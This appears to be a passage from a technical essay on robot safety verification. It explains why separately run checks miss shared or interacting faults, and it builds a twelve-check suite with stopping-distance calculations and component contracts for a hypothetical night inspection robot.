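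| Principles: priorities when rules conflict or do not fit | Leave the permitted area if that clears the way for people escaping a fire | Formal checks of stated priorities, after people have agreed on them |

A supervised robot may need certification mainly for its reactions, because a person can apply the rules and judge the exceptions. An unattended robot needs all three layers certified. The proposal therefore needs work from regulators as well as engineers, because somebody has to turn the rules that human operators learn into statements precise enough to verify. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues illustrate the framework with cases from seven fields and present it as a roadmap, not a finished procedure.

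Waymo's school bus fault is an example of where the upper layers could help. An assessor could have asked whether waiting for the bus took precedence over clearing the road. Correct priorities still might not have prevented the fault, because it also depended on a wrong prediction.

The framework is easiest to apply when a separate program makes the decisions, like the agent in Safe-ROS. A vision-language-action model has no such program for a model checker to examine. Its maker could add one that approves or blocks the model's actions, but the certificate would cover only the decisions this program can recognise and control.

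## Why checks are run separately and left incomplete

An outside assessor is useful partly because they are less likely to share the designers' mistakes. Engineers call such a check independent, but they also use the word for a check done without contact with the other checks. This lack of contact is a weakness. If the people who test the brakes never exchange assumptions or results with the people who test the cameras, nobody finds out whether the robot can stop within the distance at which it detects a person.

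Checks run by separate teams can still share errors. Suppose one team proves that the night inspection robot stops in time, and another tests its braking in a simulator. The teams never talk, but both take the braking deceleration of 2 m/s² from the same data sheet. If that figure is wrong, the proof and the simulation will both be wrong even though they agree.

Contact between teams can also spread an error. If the simulation team copies a braking figure from the proof and that figure is too high, the simulation can't expose the mistake. The teams still need to compare their assumptions, but somebody also has to measure the brakes separately.

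### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of a robot's faults. The share of faults that escape both is 1% (10% × 10%) only if the misses are statistically independent, meaning that a fault that escapes one check is just as likely as any other to escape the second. The table shows possible average outcomes for 100 faults when each check misses ten.

| Overlap between the misses | Faults that escape both checks |
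|---|---|
| Each check finds everything the other misses | 0 |
| The misses are independent | 1 |
| Both checks always find 80 easy faults, and each finds a random half of the 20 hard ones | 5 |
| Both checks miss the same ten faults | 10 |

If each check misses a share p of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that escapes both is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

For p = 0.1, a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% that multiplication gives. Some correlation is likely in practice, because a fault that appears only on a wet floor while the computer is busy is hard for almost any test to find.

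A team can't measure the overlap from its own results, because nobody has a list of the faults that both checks missed. A well-known way to estimate the total number of faults is to multiply the number found by one check by the number found by the other, then divide by the number found by both. In the example with 20 hard faults, each check finds 90 faults, and 85 of these are found by both. The estimate is 90 × 90 / 85, or about 95. The two checks together have found 95, so the team would conclude that it had found every fault, even though five remained in the robot.

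In Tuzikov's navigation tests, the 11 fake repairs passed all 162 checks run on them, about 15 each. The checks all applied the same kind of rule to the same recorded measurements, so they missed the same fakes. If each check had had an independent, even chance of rejecting a fake, only about one fake in 33,000 would have passed 15 of them.

A common-cause failure of checks can start long before anyone runs a test. If the hazard analysis leaves out people lying on the floor, the tests, the proof and the runtime monitor may all leave them out too. If one language model writes both the braking code and its tests, the same misreading of the requirement can appear in both.

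Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, summarise a week of discussions among specialists in aviation, cars, machine learning and safety engineering. They warn against claiming that safeguards are diverse without proof that they are dissimilar enough. They also call for more research into identifying common-cause failures in systems that combine several learned components. Their warning is about parts of a machine, but it applies just as well to the checks.

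### Every check passes and the robot hits the cleaner

Suppose the night robot has no separate protective stop and relies on its cameras to detect people. Three teams check it.

| Team | Requirement | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detect a standing person 1.5 m away | Recorded camera images | Pass |
| Computing | Start to brake within 0.4 seconds of detection | Lightly loaded computer | Pass |
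| Braking | Slow down by at least 2 m/s² | Dry floor | Pass |

The stopping formula gives a stopping distance of 1.16 m at the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s, so detection at 1.5 m leaves a margin of 34 cm.

One night the cleaner mops an aisle while the computer is under full load. The wet floor halves the robot's braking deceleration to 1 m/s², and the load doubles the delay to 0.8 seconds. Together, these changes raise the stopping distance to 2.33 m.

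The robot detects the cleaner 1.5 m away, covers 1.2 m before it starts to brake, and hits the cleaner at almost 1.3 m/s.

All three test reports are still true. Either problem alone would have caused a collision, because each raises the stopping distance above 1.7 m. But nobody could discover this without combining all three teams' worst-case figures in one formula. By the same formula, the robot would have stopped in time at 1.1 m/s.

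Bad conditions also tend to occur together. Suppose the floor is wet for 2% of the night and the cleaner is in the aisle for 2% of the night. Because the cleaner wets the floor, the two could coincide for nearly 2% of the night, about 50 times the 0.04% expected if they were independent. A team that tests only the brakes or only the cameras has no reason to notice this overlap.

### Faults between components

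Many faults in real robot software involve more than one component. For *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 1,402 closed bug reports from ten open-source projects. They found 364 interaction bugs and studied a random sample of 121.

| Where the bug lies | Bugs | Largest single cause |
|---|---|---|
| Between programs on the robot | 83 | Wrong connections, such as two names for the same message channel (23) |
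| Between software and hardware | 18 | Poor management of the hardware, such as giving two controllers the same joint (9) |
| Between the robot and its surroundings | 20 | Faulty collision detection (9) |

One Nav2 bug shows how ordinary tests can miss such a fault. When a new map arrives, one part of the localisation program deletes the old map from memory. If a laser scan arrives at that moment, another part tries to compare it with the deleted map, and the program crashes. Otherwise the two parts work together, so a test can pass if no scan arrives at that moment.

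Suppose the dangerous moment lasts 5 ms and a scan arrives every 100 ms. A test that changes the map once has about a 5% chance of causing the crash, so it will usually pass. But a robot that changes its map once a night would crash about every three weeks.

Chen and colleagues could determine the effects of 86 bugs. Of these, 27 crashed some of the software, and seven kept the robot from properly ending what it was doing. In one Nav2 case, a user's request to cancel a task crashed the control program, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. An unattended robot has nobody nearby to press the emergency stop, so it would need a protective stop that doesn't depend on the control program.

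Not all of the 121 bugs show that components need joint testing, because the study defines an interaction broadly. For example, the route planner crashed when a line on the map started and ended at the same point, which a unit test of the function involved could have caught. But a fault inside one component can still be hard to see by looking at that component alone. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems, in which failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file.

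Components can also fail in combination because somebody has misconfigured them. Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl (2024), in *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS*, analysed 228 questions from a help forum and sorted the problems into 50 types. They explain that ROS components often depend on undocumented assumptions that no software checks. In one example, a program needed a left camera image, a right camera image and a third image that another program computed from those two. The computation took so long that newer left and right images had replaced the matching ones before the third was ready. None of the programs was broken, but the one that needed all three images kept skipping them.

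Canelas and colleagues then searched research papers from 2018 to 2022 for ways to detect such errors. They found 18 techniques, but these didn't cover 27 of the 50 types. None covered mismatches in timing, although the paper mentions a newer tool that covers some of them. The paper also lists surface grip as a condition that can require different settings, so the night robot's trouble on the wet floor is partly a configuration error. Forum questions can't show how common these errors are, but earlier studies cited in the paper put them at 27% of the bugs in driverless-car software and 20% in two drone autopilots.

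### Module scores and crashes

If errors in one module reliably caused crashes, a developer could learn a lot about the whole robot by testing each module alone. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, examined this link in simulation on Pylot, an open-source driving system. They took 100 runs in which the car had driven normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. For perception, they moved or resized the boxes marking detected objects. For prediction and planning, they shifted points on the expected paths of other road users or on the car's own path. They ran each experiment three times. The table shows the average share of runs that failed, with the maximum error size in brackets.

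| Module | Small error | Moderate error | Extreme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% (10%) | 4% (20%) | 19% (50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

The paper gives 6% for moderate perception errors, but its three repeats (3%, 1% and 9%) average 4%. Either way, moderate errors in one module caused failures in at most 17% of runs on average. A car can misjudge the size of a distant parked van and still drive safely past it. A drop in a module's score after an update may therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on where the errors occur.

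These percentages probably understate the danger of real errors. The car had already completed all 100 runs without trouble, so many may have contained little to hit. Random errors also tend to cancel out over successive images, whereas a detector that fails to recognise a crouching person may miss that person in every image.

Good module scores don't guarantee safety either, as the night robot's collision shows. Many crashes also can't be traced to a single module. Wang and colleagues examined collisions that two existing scenario-search tools produced with Pylot. They could not attribute 47 of the 98 collisions from one tool to a single module, or 190 of the 265 from the other. Typically, several modules had made errors before the crash, so repairing only the worst one might not have prevented it.

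Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction. They would instead measure the component's performance and derive the required performance from the system's safety requirement. This would change the night robot's perception requirement. At 1.5 m/s, with the slow computer and the wet floor, the cameras would have to detect a standing person from at least 2.33 m away, so a detector that is perfect only up to 1.5 m would not meet the requirement.

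### Why the checks stay apart

Robot makers get many components from others. Chen and colleagues note that separate projects and teams tend to develop and maintain each subsystem, and Farrell and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of unexpected interactions. Suppliers may also share little for commercial reasons. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that companies treat their training data as a competitive advantage, which makes their models harder to evaluate. They also describe how safety and security teams within one company can be just as separate.

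Few companies could build every component themselves, but they can still get much of the missing information from suppliers. For example, a buyer can require a supplier to state a component's longest delay under full load without asking to see its training data or program code.

Another obstacle is that the tools describe the robot differently. A model checker may record a person only as "near" or "far", while a simulator uses exact coordinates and a neural network receives pixels. If "near" means within 2 m in the model but the perception tests stop at 1.5 m, both checks can pass although nobody has tested whether the robot detects a person 1.8 m away. Farrell and colleagues raise two questions that are still open: how engineers can be sure that different techniques are verifying the same property, and whether they can express the combined confidence as a number.

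One case study in their report shows that researchers can connect such tools for a small task. A robot and a person assemble a table together, and before the robot hands over a table leg, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must all be right. The researchers checked the handover with formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each method to improve the models or requirements of the others. Farrell and colleagues say that extending this approach beyond narrowly defined tasks is an open problem. A company could therefore combine its checks in this way for one critical action, such as stopping for a person, but probably not yet for a whole robot.

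The researchers who develop the methods are divided too. Farrell and colleagues brought together two workshop communities that study reliable autonomous systems. The formal methods specialists often lack detailed industrial-scale cases, while the researchers who work on software agents and robots tend not to know what formal methods can do. Chur and colleagues describe a similar gap between robotics and software testing. Software engineers have written comprehensive testing standards, but much robot testing is still improvised. These divisions could close, but changing a research field takes years. A company can act sooner by putting a tester and a robotics engineer on the same team.

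Standards often reinforce the separation because each covers one concern. Troubitsyna and colleagues found that the car industry's safety and cybersecurity standards give no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment, so companies have developed their own inconsistent procedures. The two concerns can also conflict, since security requires frequent updates and safety engineers traditionally want few changes. Suppose a security update encrypts the night robot's camera messages and delays them by another 0.1 seconds. The update may pass every security check, but the robot would now need another 15 cm to stop.

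Standards committees can avoid this. For example, an engineer who applies the distance formula in ISO 13855 to a light curtain already has to get figures from several components.

### Why the checks stop early

Testing a complete system is expensive. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) describes a salvage mission whose full test needs a command centre, complete robots, a real location service and a real radio or satellite link. Developers therefore usually test in phases. In the software-only phase, they replace the robots' communication interfaces with stand-ins such as shared variables. This is much cheaper, but a shared variable passes on its value almost instantly, so the test will not reveal problems caused by a slow link.

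Testing time also rises quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose ten things about the night robot's work can each be normal or bad, such as the floor, the computer load and the battery. Testing all 1,024 combinations for ten minutes each would take a week without a break. With 20 conditions, it would take 20 years. Simulation can shorten this for the conditions it models well, but no team has the budget to test every combination. A team can still choose which ones to test. For example, the wet floor and the slow computer belong in the same test because both lengthen the stopping distance.

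There is less evidence about deadlines. In the interviews with nine driverless-car companies, two people said that time and resources limited their testing. Troubitsyna and colleagues contrast the quick release cycles of autonomous systems with the slow, largely manual work of evaluating a safety case. If a maker releases new software every month but its field trials take six weeks, it never finishes testing one version before the next replaces it. The maker could release less often or repeat only the tests that a change affects. To choose those tests, it needs to know how the components depend on one another, and isolated teams do not collect that information.

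Specialists, like the nine companies, have no agreed rule for when a team has tested enough. Farrell and colleagues list the number of tests needed as an open question. Troubitsyna and colleagues add that without a standard set of test scenarios, it is difficult to judge whether a company's own set is complete. Each team can therefore decide for itself when to stop. The braking team may have run every line of its code, and the perception team may have tested every kind of lighting on its list, without either having considered the wet floor. A company can partly avoid this by setting a limit on the failure rate before testing begins and working out how many trials without a failure would support it, but it will still learn little about conditions the trials didn't include.

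Better organisation and more money can't change the fact that a robot's surroundings are unbounded. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. New kinds of objects, such as new road furniture, also appear after training. Troubitsyna and colleagues accept that some real-world dangers will always be unforeseen.

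Operators can reduce surprises by restricting where the robot works. Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes in places such as closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly limit the robot's tasks and the people it meets. The night robot's plant is much simpler than a city street, but a machine there can still leak oil onto the floor, and the robot's brakes may never have been tested on oil.

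## What a full verification suite would include

One remedy for separate checks is to run several kinds of checks on the same robot and investigate every disagreement between them. Researchers have tried this on single tasks.

### Three methods on one handover

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that hands table legs to a person. The robot picks up a leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. Its sensors must confirm the person's gaze, hand position and pull before it lets go. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

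They started with a model checker that calculates the probability of each outcome. Nobody had measured the sensors' accuracy, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. The model gave a success rate of almost 100%, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three conditions held. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The simulated robot dropped the leg about a fifth of the time, a failure that was not in the model.

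The simulator was also wrong. The real robot picked up and carried the leg 100 times and dropped it only three times. Ten volunteers then took the leg from the robot ten times each, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. Seven failed because the robot did not detect a gentle pull, three because it lost track of the leg, and two because it dropped the leg.

The researchers used these results to correct the simulator. They replaced its default values for weights and materials, let the simulated person pull more gently, and made the tracking fail occasionally. The success rate across 500 runs rose to 87.8%. In one run, the robot's control program crashed because it could not reach the motion planner in time, which had not happened in the trials. If the real robot crashes equally often, there is an 82% chance that no crash will occur in 100 trials.

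The model needed more than new failure rates. The trials had given failures per handover, but the model applied them to every reading, so the modelled robot could simply try again. When the researchers allowed each sensor one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the dropped legs and the crash gave 88.0%:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The four factors are the chances that the robot detects the pull, keeps track of the leg, keeps its grip and avoids the crash.

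All three methods now agreed, but the researchers had fitted the model and the simulator to the trials, so the three results were not independent. If we treat the 100 trials as independent, they give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94%, which is enough by itself to reject the claim that the robot met the factory requirement. Combining the methods was more useful for finding the crash and for covering rules that one method could not test.

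| Rule | Model checking | Simulation | User trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | Holds in every case | 53 tests, no failures | Never tested |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | 63 failures in 500 tests | 20 failures in 98 tests |
| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of a person | Not in the model | Never tested | 90 tests, no failures |

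The paper's text gives 78 failures for the starting speed, but its results list 78 passes and 20 failures. The trials alone would never have tested the first rule, because the volunteers were always ready to take the leg. The simulator alone would have missed the last rule, because the simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot.

### Requirements the hardware could not meet

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the verification of a robot arm for catching space debris, which began when the arm was almost finished. The team wrote the arm's 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into formal logic. They then proved properties of the programs that filter the camera's data and choose where to grip, and built runtime monitors for eight of the requirements.

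Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. The engineers met one by placing the camera at the right distance by hand, and another by keeping the target still. They checked the third by watching the arm move. Nobody could hold the target still in orbit, so a working version would need to detect whether the target is moving.

Two other requirements held in simulation but failed on the real arm. The arm's safety mode prevented it from pulling the target as far as required, and the gripper could not always reach the required force of 180 newtons (N), which was its maximum. The engineers lowered the minimum pulling distance from 0.3 to 0.2 and accepted any force from 100 to 180 N. The paper gives the distance in metres in one place and in centimetres in another. This inconsistency is a good reason to specify units at every interface between components.

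Lowering a requirement until the machine meets it can be reasonable, but only if the lower value is still safe. The engineers based the new range of forces on experiments. In a separate test, they deliberately reduced the force to 40 N, and the target slipped out of the gripper. The monitors for force and pulling distance both detected the fault, but only from log files after the run. To prevent an accident, the monitors would have to run while the robot is working, and the robot would have to react to them.

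### What published proposals recommend

*An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* argues that more autonomous robots need much stronger verification because they have no human to fall back on. Several groups have proposed what that verification should include.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), also known as the RAIN principles, is a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as nuclear sites. It recommends that engineers use formal methods early, then simulation, then physical tests, apply the strongest methods to the parts that matter most for safety, and trace every requirement through to the finished robot. One of its checks is very close to the night robot's problem. Where software keeps a robot away from a physical barrier, engineers should calculate the robot's reaction and braking distance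 at full speed and make sure it starts braking early enough.

In their 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues focus on combining verification results. Engineers can apply several methods to the same part, as in the handover study, or choose the best method for each part and connect the parts through written specifications. One group at their workshop also rated robots from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open the surroundings are and how quickly a human must be able to take over. They suggest rating verification methods the same way, so that a team can match methods to its robot. The ratings are subjective, and somebody would still have to rate the methods.

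*Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports on an article in the journal *npj Health Systems* about robots controlled by foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The proposal starts with cyberattacks and requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. Testers should also try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sounds. Such robots are still far from routine use. In the clearest medical example, a robot performed two stages of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and even eight perfect results would be consistent with a failure rate of 31%.

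All three proposals combine several safeguards and continue checking after the robot starts work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* also covers the period from before deployment until after an accident. Some of this agreement comes from a shared source, since the RAIN principles and the 2026 report both cite the handover study. The proposals differ mainly in emphasis. A nuclear operator following the RAIN principles would probably start with the most dangerous component, while a hospital following the healthcare scheme would start by securing the robot against attackers.

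### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. Farrell and colleagues describe a planetary rover with four components, each verified by a different method. Contracts written in formal logic link the components, so engineers can reason about the whole rover without using one method for everything.

Contracts fit together if another component or the operating domain guarantees each assumption, and if the guarantees together imply the safety requirement. The next table shows the three test reports for the camera-only night robot as contracts, including the fact that the test images came from a lit aisle.

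| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and person detector | A standing person in a lit aisle | Detection at least 1.5 m away |
| Computer | A light load | Braking starts within 0.4 seconds of detection |
| Brakes | A dry floor and a speed of at most 1.5 m/s | Deceleration of at least 2 m/s² |

An engineer can find three problems here without running a test. The cleaner mops the aisles, so nothing guarantees a dry floor. The computer sometimes runs at full load. The plant may be dark at night, so the robot needs a lamp or the lights have to stay on.

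The teams then measure the delay and the braking again under the real conditions, and get 0.8 seconds and 1 m/s². The contract for the whole robot requires the detection distance to exceed the stopping distance:

1.5 m > v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 m/s the right-hand side is 2.33 m, so the contract fails before the robot meets the cleaner.

The same check exposes a mistake in the version of the robot with a certified scanner. The scanner's protected zone reaches 3 m ahead, which is enough on a dry floor when a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. If the wet floor halves the braking, the robot and the person together cover almost 4.8 m before the robot stops. To keep that distance within 3 m, the robot can travel no faster than about 0.95 m/s. A limit of 0.9 m/s leaves a 15 cm margin and also satisfies the cameras' contract for a standing person.

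Contracts are harder to write for learned components. A person detector cannot be guaranteed to detect everyone, so its contract has to state a probability, such as missing a person in at most one of 1,000 approaches. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 3,000 independent approaches without a miss. A vision-language-action model may have no useful contract, because nobody can list everything it might do.

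The RAIN principles recommend placing a simpler "governor" between such a component and the rest of the robot, so that engineers can write and verify the governor's contract instead. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues for separate safeguards. It distinguishes three kinds of safety: actions that respect physical limits, decisions that suit the situation, and behaviour that matches what people intend and expect. A governor that limits speed covers only the first, so it would not stop a robot from parking in front of an emergency exit.

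Farrell and colleagues expect languages for component contracts to take 10 to 20 years. This may be too pessimistic, because their workshop took place in 2024, before AI agents were widely used to write proofs about robot software. A team can also begin without a special language, since the three contracts above fit in a spreadsheet.

### The twelve checks

The table lists the checks in a full suite. The last column gives a published basis for each check or marks it as inferred from the failures and calculations in earlier sections. Most of the exact pass conditions are also inferred, because the proposals give general advice rather than specific limits.

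| Check | Question it answers | Pass condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards traced to requirements | Has the team dealt with every hazard it knows about? | Every hazard has a requirement, and every requirement has a passed check | RAIN principles |
| Component checks | Does each part work when its assumptions hold? | Every guarantee holds, with the strongest evidence for the most critical parts | RAIN principles |
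| Contracts at each interface | Do the parts work together? | Something guarantees every assumption, and the combined figures meet the safety requirement | Farrell and colleagues |
| Timing under load | How late can a reaction be? | The longest delay on a busy computer stays within its contract | Inferred |
| Whole-system scenarios | Does the complete robot do its job safely? | No safety violation in a number of trials fixed beforehand, and the robot completes its task | Webster and colleagues |
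| Injected faults | Does the robot react when something breaks? | It reaches a safe state before it can hurt anyone | Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues; time limit inferred |
| Security | Can an attacker control or mislead the robot? | Forged commands and misleading inputs cause no unsafe movement | Nandi |
| Safe state and recovery | What happens if the robot stops with nobody there? | It waits without creating a new hazard, and people can remove it even if it is completely dead | RAIN principles; waiting unattended inferred |
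| Limits of the operating domain | Do the conditions behind the other checks still hold? | The robot stops or slows before it crosses a limit, or a named person enforces the limit | Concept from Farrell and colleagues; test inferred |
| Staged release | Do faults appear in real work that tests missed? | Each stage ends without a serious event before the next begins | Inferred |
| Monitoring in service | Is the robot still as safe as it was when tested? | Every broken assumption triggers an alarm and a safe reaction | RAIN principles |
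| Checks after a change | Is the old evidence still valid? | Every affected check passes again before the change goes into use | RAIN principles; choice of checks inferred |

A timing test on the night robot covers 30,000 scans in 50 minutes, at ten scans a second. If no reaction exceeds the time limit, the rule of three puts the share of slow reactions below one in 10,000. Scans from the same hour are hardly independent, so the team should repeat the test on different nights and while the computer is hot.

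When the night robot loses power, springs brake its wheels and keep them locked, so a cleaner cannot push it out of a doorway unless it has a manual brake release. Under the RAIN principles, engineers should show that people can reach or remove a robot even if all of it has failed. For the night robot, they can check this with one test with the battery disconnected.

Some limits of the operating domain, such as a wet floor, are hard for the robot to detect in advance. The team can assume the floor is always wet and set a lower speed, or close each wet aisle to the robot until it dries. A closed aisle needs a person or a gate to keep the robot out, and that person or gate becomes part of the safety case.

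Staged release means starting with a few robots and adding more only after a period without serious events. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears about once in 50 nights. One robot working for 30 nights has a 45% chance of revealing it. Ten robots have a 99.8% chance in the same time, but they also expose more people to the fault. Starting with one supervised robot is therefore sensible, even though many faults won't appear at that stage. After any serious event, the operator should stop every robot with the same software.

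### The suite applied to the night robot

The next table shows the suite for the night robot with a certified scanner, cameras and a new speed limit of 0.9 m/s. The figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to choose its own from its hazard analysis.

| Check | What the team does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards traced to requirements | Lists the ways the robot could hit a cleaner, fall down the steps or block an exit | Each one leads to a requirement and a passed check |
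| Component checks | Brakes 60 times on a mopped floor with worn tyres | Every stop reaches at least 1 m/s² |
| Contracts at each interface | Puts the worst speed, delay and braking into one calculation | The robot and a walking cleaner together cover at most 2.85 m, inside the 3 m zone |
| Timing under load | Runs mapping, logging and video upload together while timing 30,000 scans | The planner never takes more than 0.8 seconds to order a stop |
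| Whole-system scenarios | Pulls a dummy towards the robot at 1.6 m/s on a wet floor while the computer is busy | No contact in 60 trials, and the robot then finishes its route |
| Injected faults | Unplugs the scanner, repeats an old scan and crashes the planner | The robot starts to brake within 0.4 seconds each time |
| Security | Sends forged speed commands over the plant's wireless network | The robot ignores them, and the protective stop still works |
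| Safe state and recovery | Cuts the power in a doorway, on a ramp and beside an emergency exit | The robot does not roll, and one person can move it within a minute |
| Limits of the operating domain | Sends the robot towards an unmapped corridor and a steep ramp, and switches off its lamp | It stops before it enters, or as soon as the lamp fails |
| Staged release | Runs one robot for 30 supervised nights, then alone, then adds others | No injury, contact or failed protective stop |
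| Monitoring in service | Logs every delay and makes a test stop in each area that often gets wet | The robot slows or stops if a figure is worse than its contract allows |
| Checks after a change | Looks up which contracts the change affects | The affected rows pass again |

Sixty trials without contact still allow a failure rate of about 5%, so the dummy test cannot support the whole safety claim. It mainly checks whether the calculation has left something out. If the dummy touches the robot even though the calculation predicts 15 cm of clearance, one of the figures is wrong, and the team has to find out which. The dropped table legs revealed the gap in the handover model in the same way.

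The repeated scan is the most revealing injected fault. The old scan arrives on time and looks normal, so the robot has to detect that the scan is not changing while its wheels are turning.

### Re-running checks after a change

Repeating all 12 checks after every update would be safest, but the supervised nights alone take a month. The RAIN principles recommend assessing each modification against the original design and the evidence for it. Contracts make this easier because they record which parts depend on one another.

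| Change | Contract affected | Checks to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| The planner brakes at 2 m instead of 2.5 m | Planner | Stopping calculation and scenarios with a walking person |
| The plant gets a new floor coating | Brakes | Braking tests, stopping calculation and wet-floor scenarios |
| An update encrypts the camera messages | Computer | Timing, security and stopping calculation |
| Cleaners start to work every night | Operating domain | Hazard analysis, the level of the protective stop and recovery |

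Two of these changes involve no new software. The developer may never hear about the floor or the cleaners, so the plant's owner needs a list of changes to report.

The list of contracts can be incomplete. Before Waymo's school bus fault, for example, an engineer might not have listed any connection between predicting other drivers' intentions and staying stopped for a bus. A short set of whole-robot tests should therefore run after every update, regardless of the contract results. For the night robot, these tests could check that it stops for a walking person, stays stopped until the path is clear, and keeps away from the steps.

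Developers should add tests to this set when a robot fails in service. Caldas and colleagues describe developers who record odd behaviour on a working robot and recreate it in simulation. If the night robot stops for steam from a leaking pipe, its developer can replay the scans after each update. A fix that makes the robot ignore steam must also pass a test with a person standing in the steam.

### Cost and a small budget

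The handover study shows roughly how much work is involved. The model had about 300 lines of code. Its final version took at most 90 seconds to build, and each property took under a minute to check. A simulated handover took 69 seconds, so 500 of them would take nearly ten hours on one laptop. The user trials needed ten volunteers, a motion-tracking system and the robot itself. Webster and colleagues list the extra modelling as a limitation of their approach, but they also used the model and simulations to work out what to measure before they invited any volunteers.

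Language models have since reduced the work of writing models, proofs and monitors. They have reduced the physical work of testing much less, because people still have to wet the floor, wear out the tyres and pull the test dummy.

A team with little money can start by lowering the robot's speed, which costs nothing. At 0.5 m/s, the night robot stops within 0.53 m, even with a slow computer and a wet floor. A 5 km inspection route would then take 2 hours 47 minutes instead of 56 minutes, which still fits easily into a night. Lower speed also makes any collision less severe.

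The next steps are to list the hazards, write contracts for everything involved in stopping, and measure the brakes and the delay under bad conditions. The measurements might take a few days. The team should then spend most of its remaining money on an independent protective stop and on trying to make it fail. This follows the RAIN principles, which advise using the strongest methods where a failure would do the most harm.

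A simple simulator is probably the next most useful addition. The same white paper cites a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who looked at 33 bugs from a robot's field test and could reproduce all but one in a low-fidelity simulation. This suggests that a small team can postpone expensive graphics and detailed physics, although a simple simulator might not have found those bugs beforehand, since the researchers already knew what to look for. The team can also postpone proofs about neural networks, as long as the robot's safety does not depend on those networks.

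### Whether a complete suite is possible

No suite is ever complete, because nobody can list every situation a robot will meet. The 12 checks all depend on the hazard analysis, so they share any gap in it. A fully ticked table could even make things worse if a manager takes it to mean that the robot is safe.

A suite can still be complete in the narrower sense that every known hazard has a requirement, every requirement has a check, and every assumption has something that guarantees it. If these are laid out in a table, an outsider can verify completeness by looking for empty cells. Several of the failures described earlier would have left an empty cell, including the night robot's wet floor and the drone that switched off its rotors after a single false height reading.

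Marking a cell empty is useful only if the team acts on it. Suppose the night robot's team cannot get results for braking on oil before the release date. The team can add "no oil on the floor" to the operating domain, but then somebody has to inspect the aisles for leaks before each shift. If the plant has nobody to do this, the robot should stay out of aisles where machines could leak.
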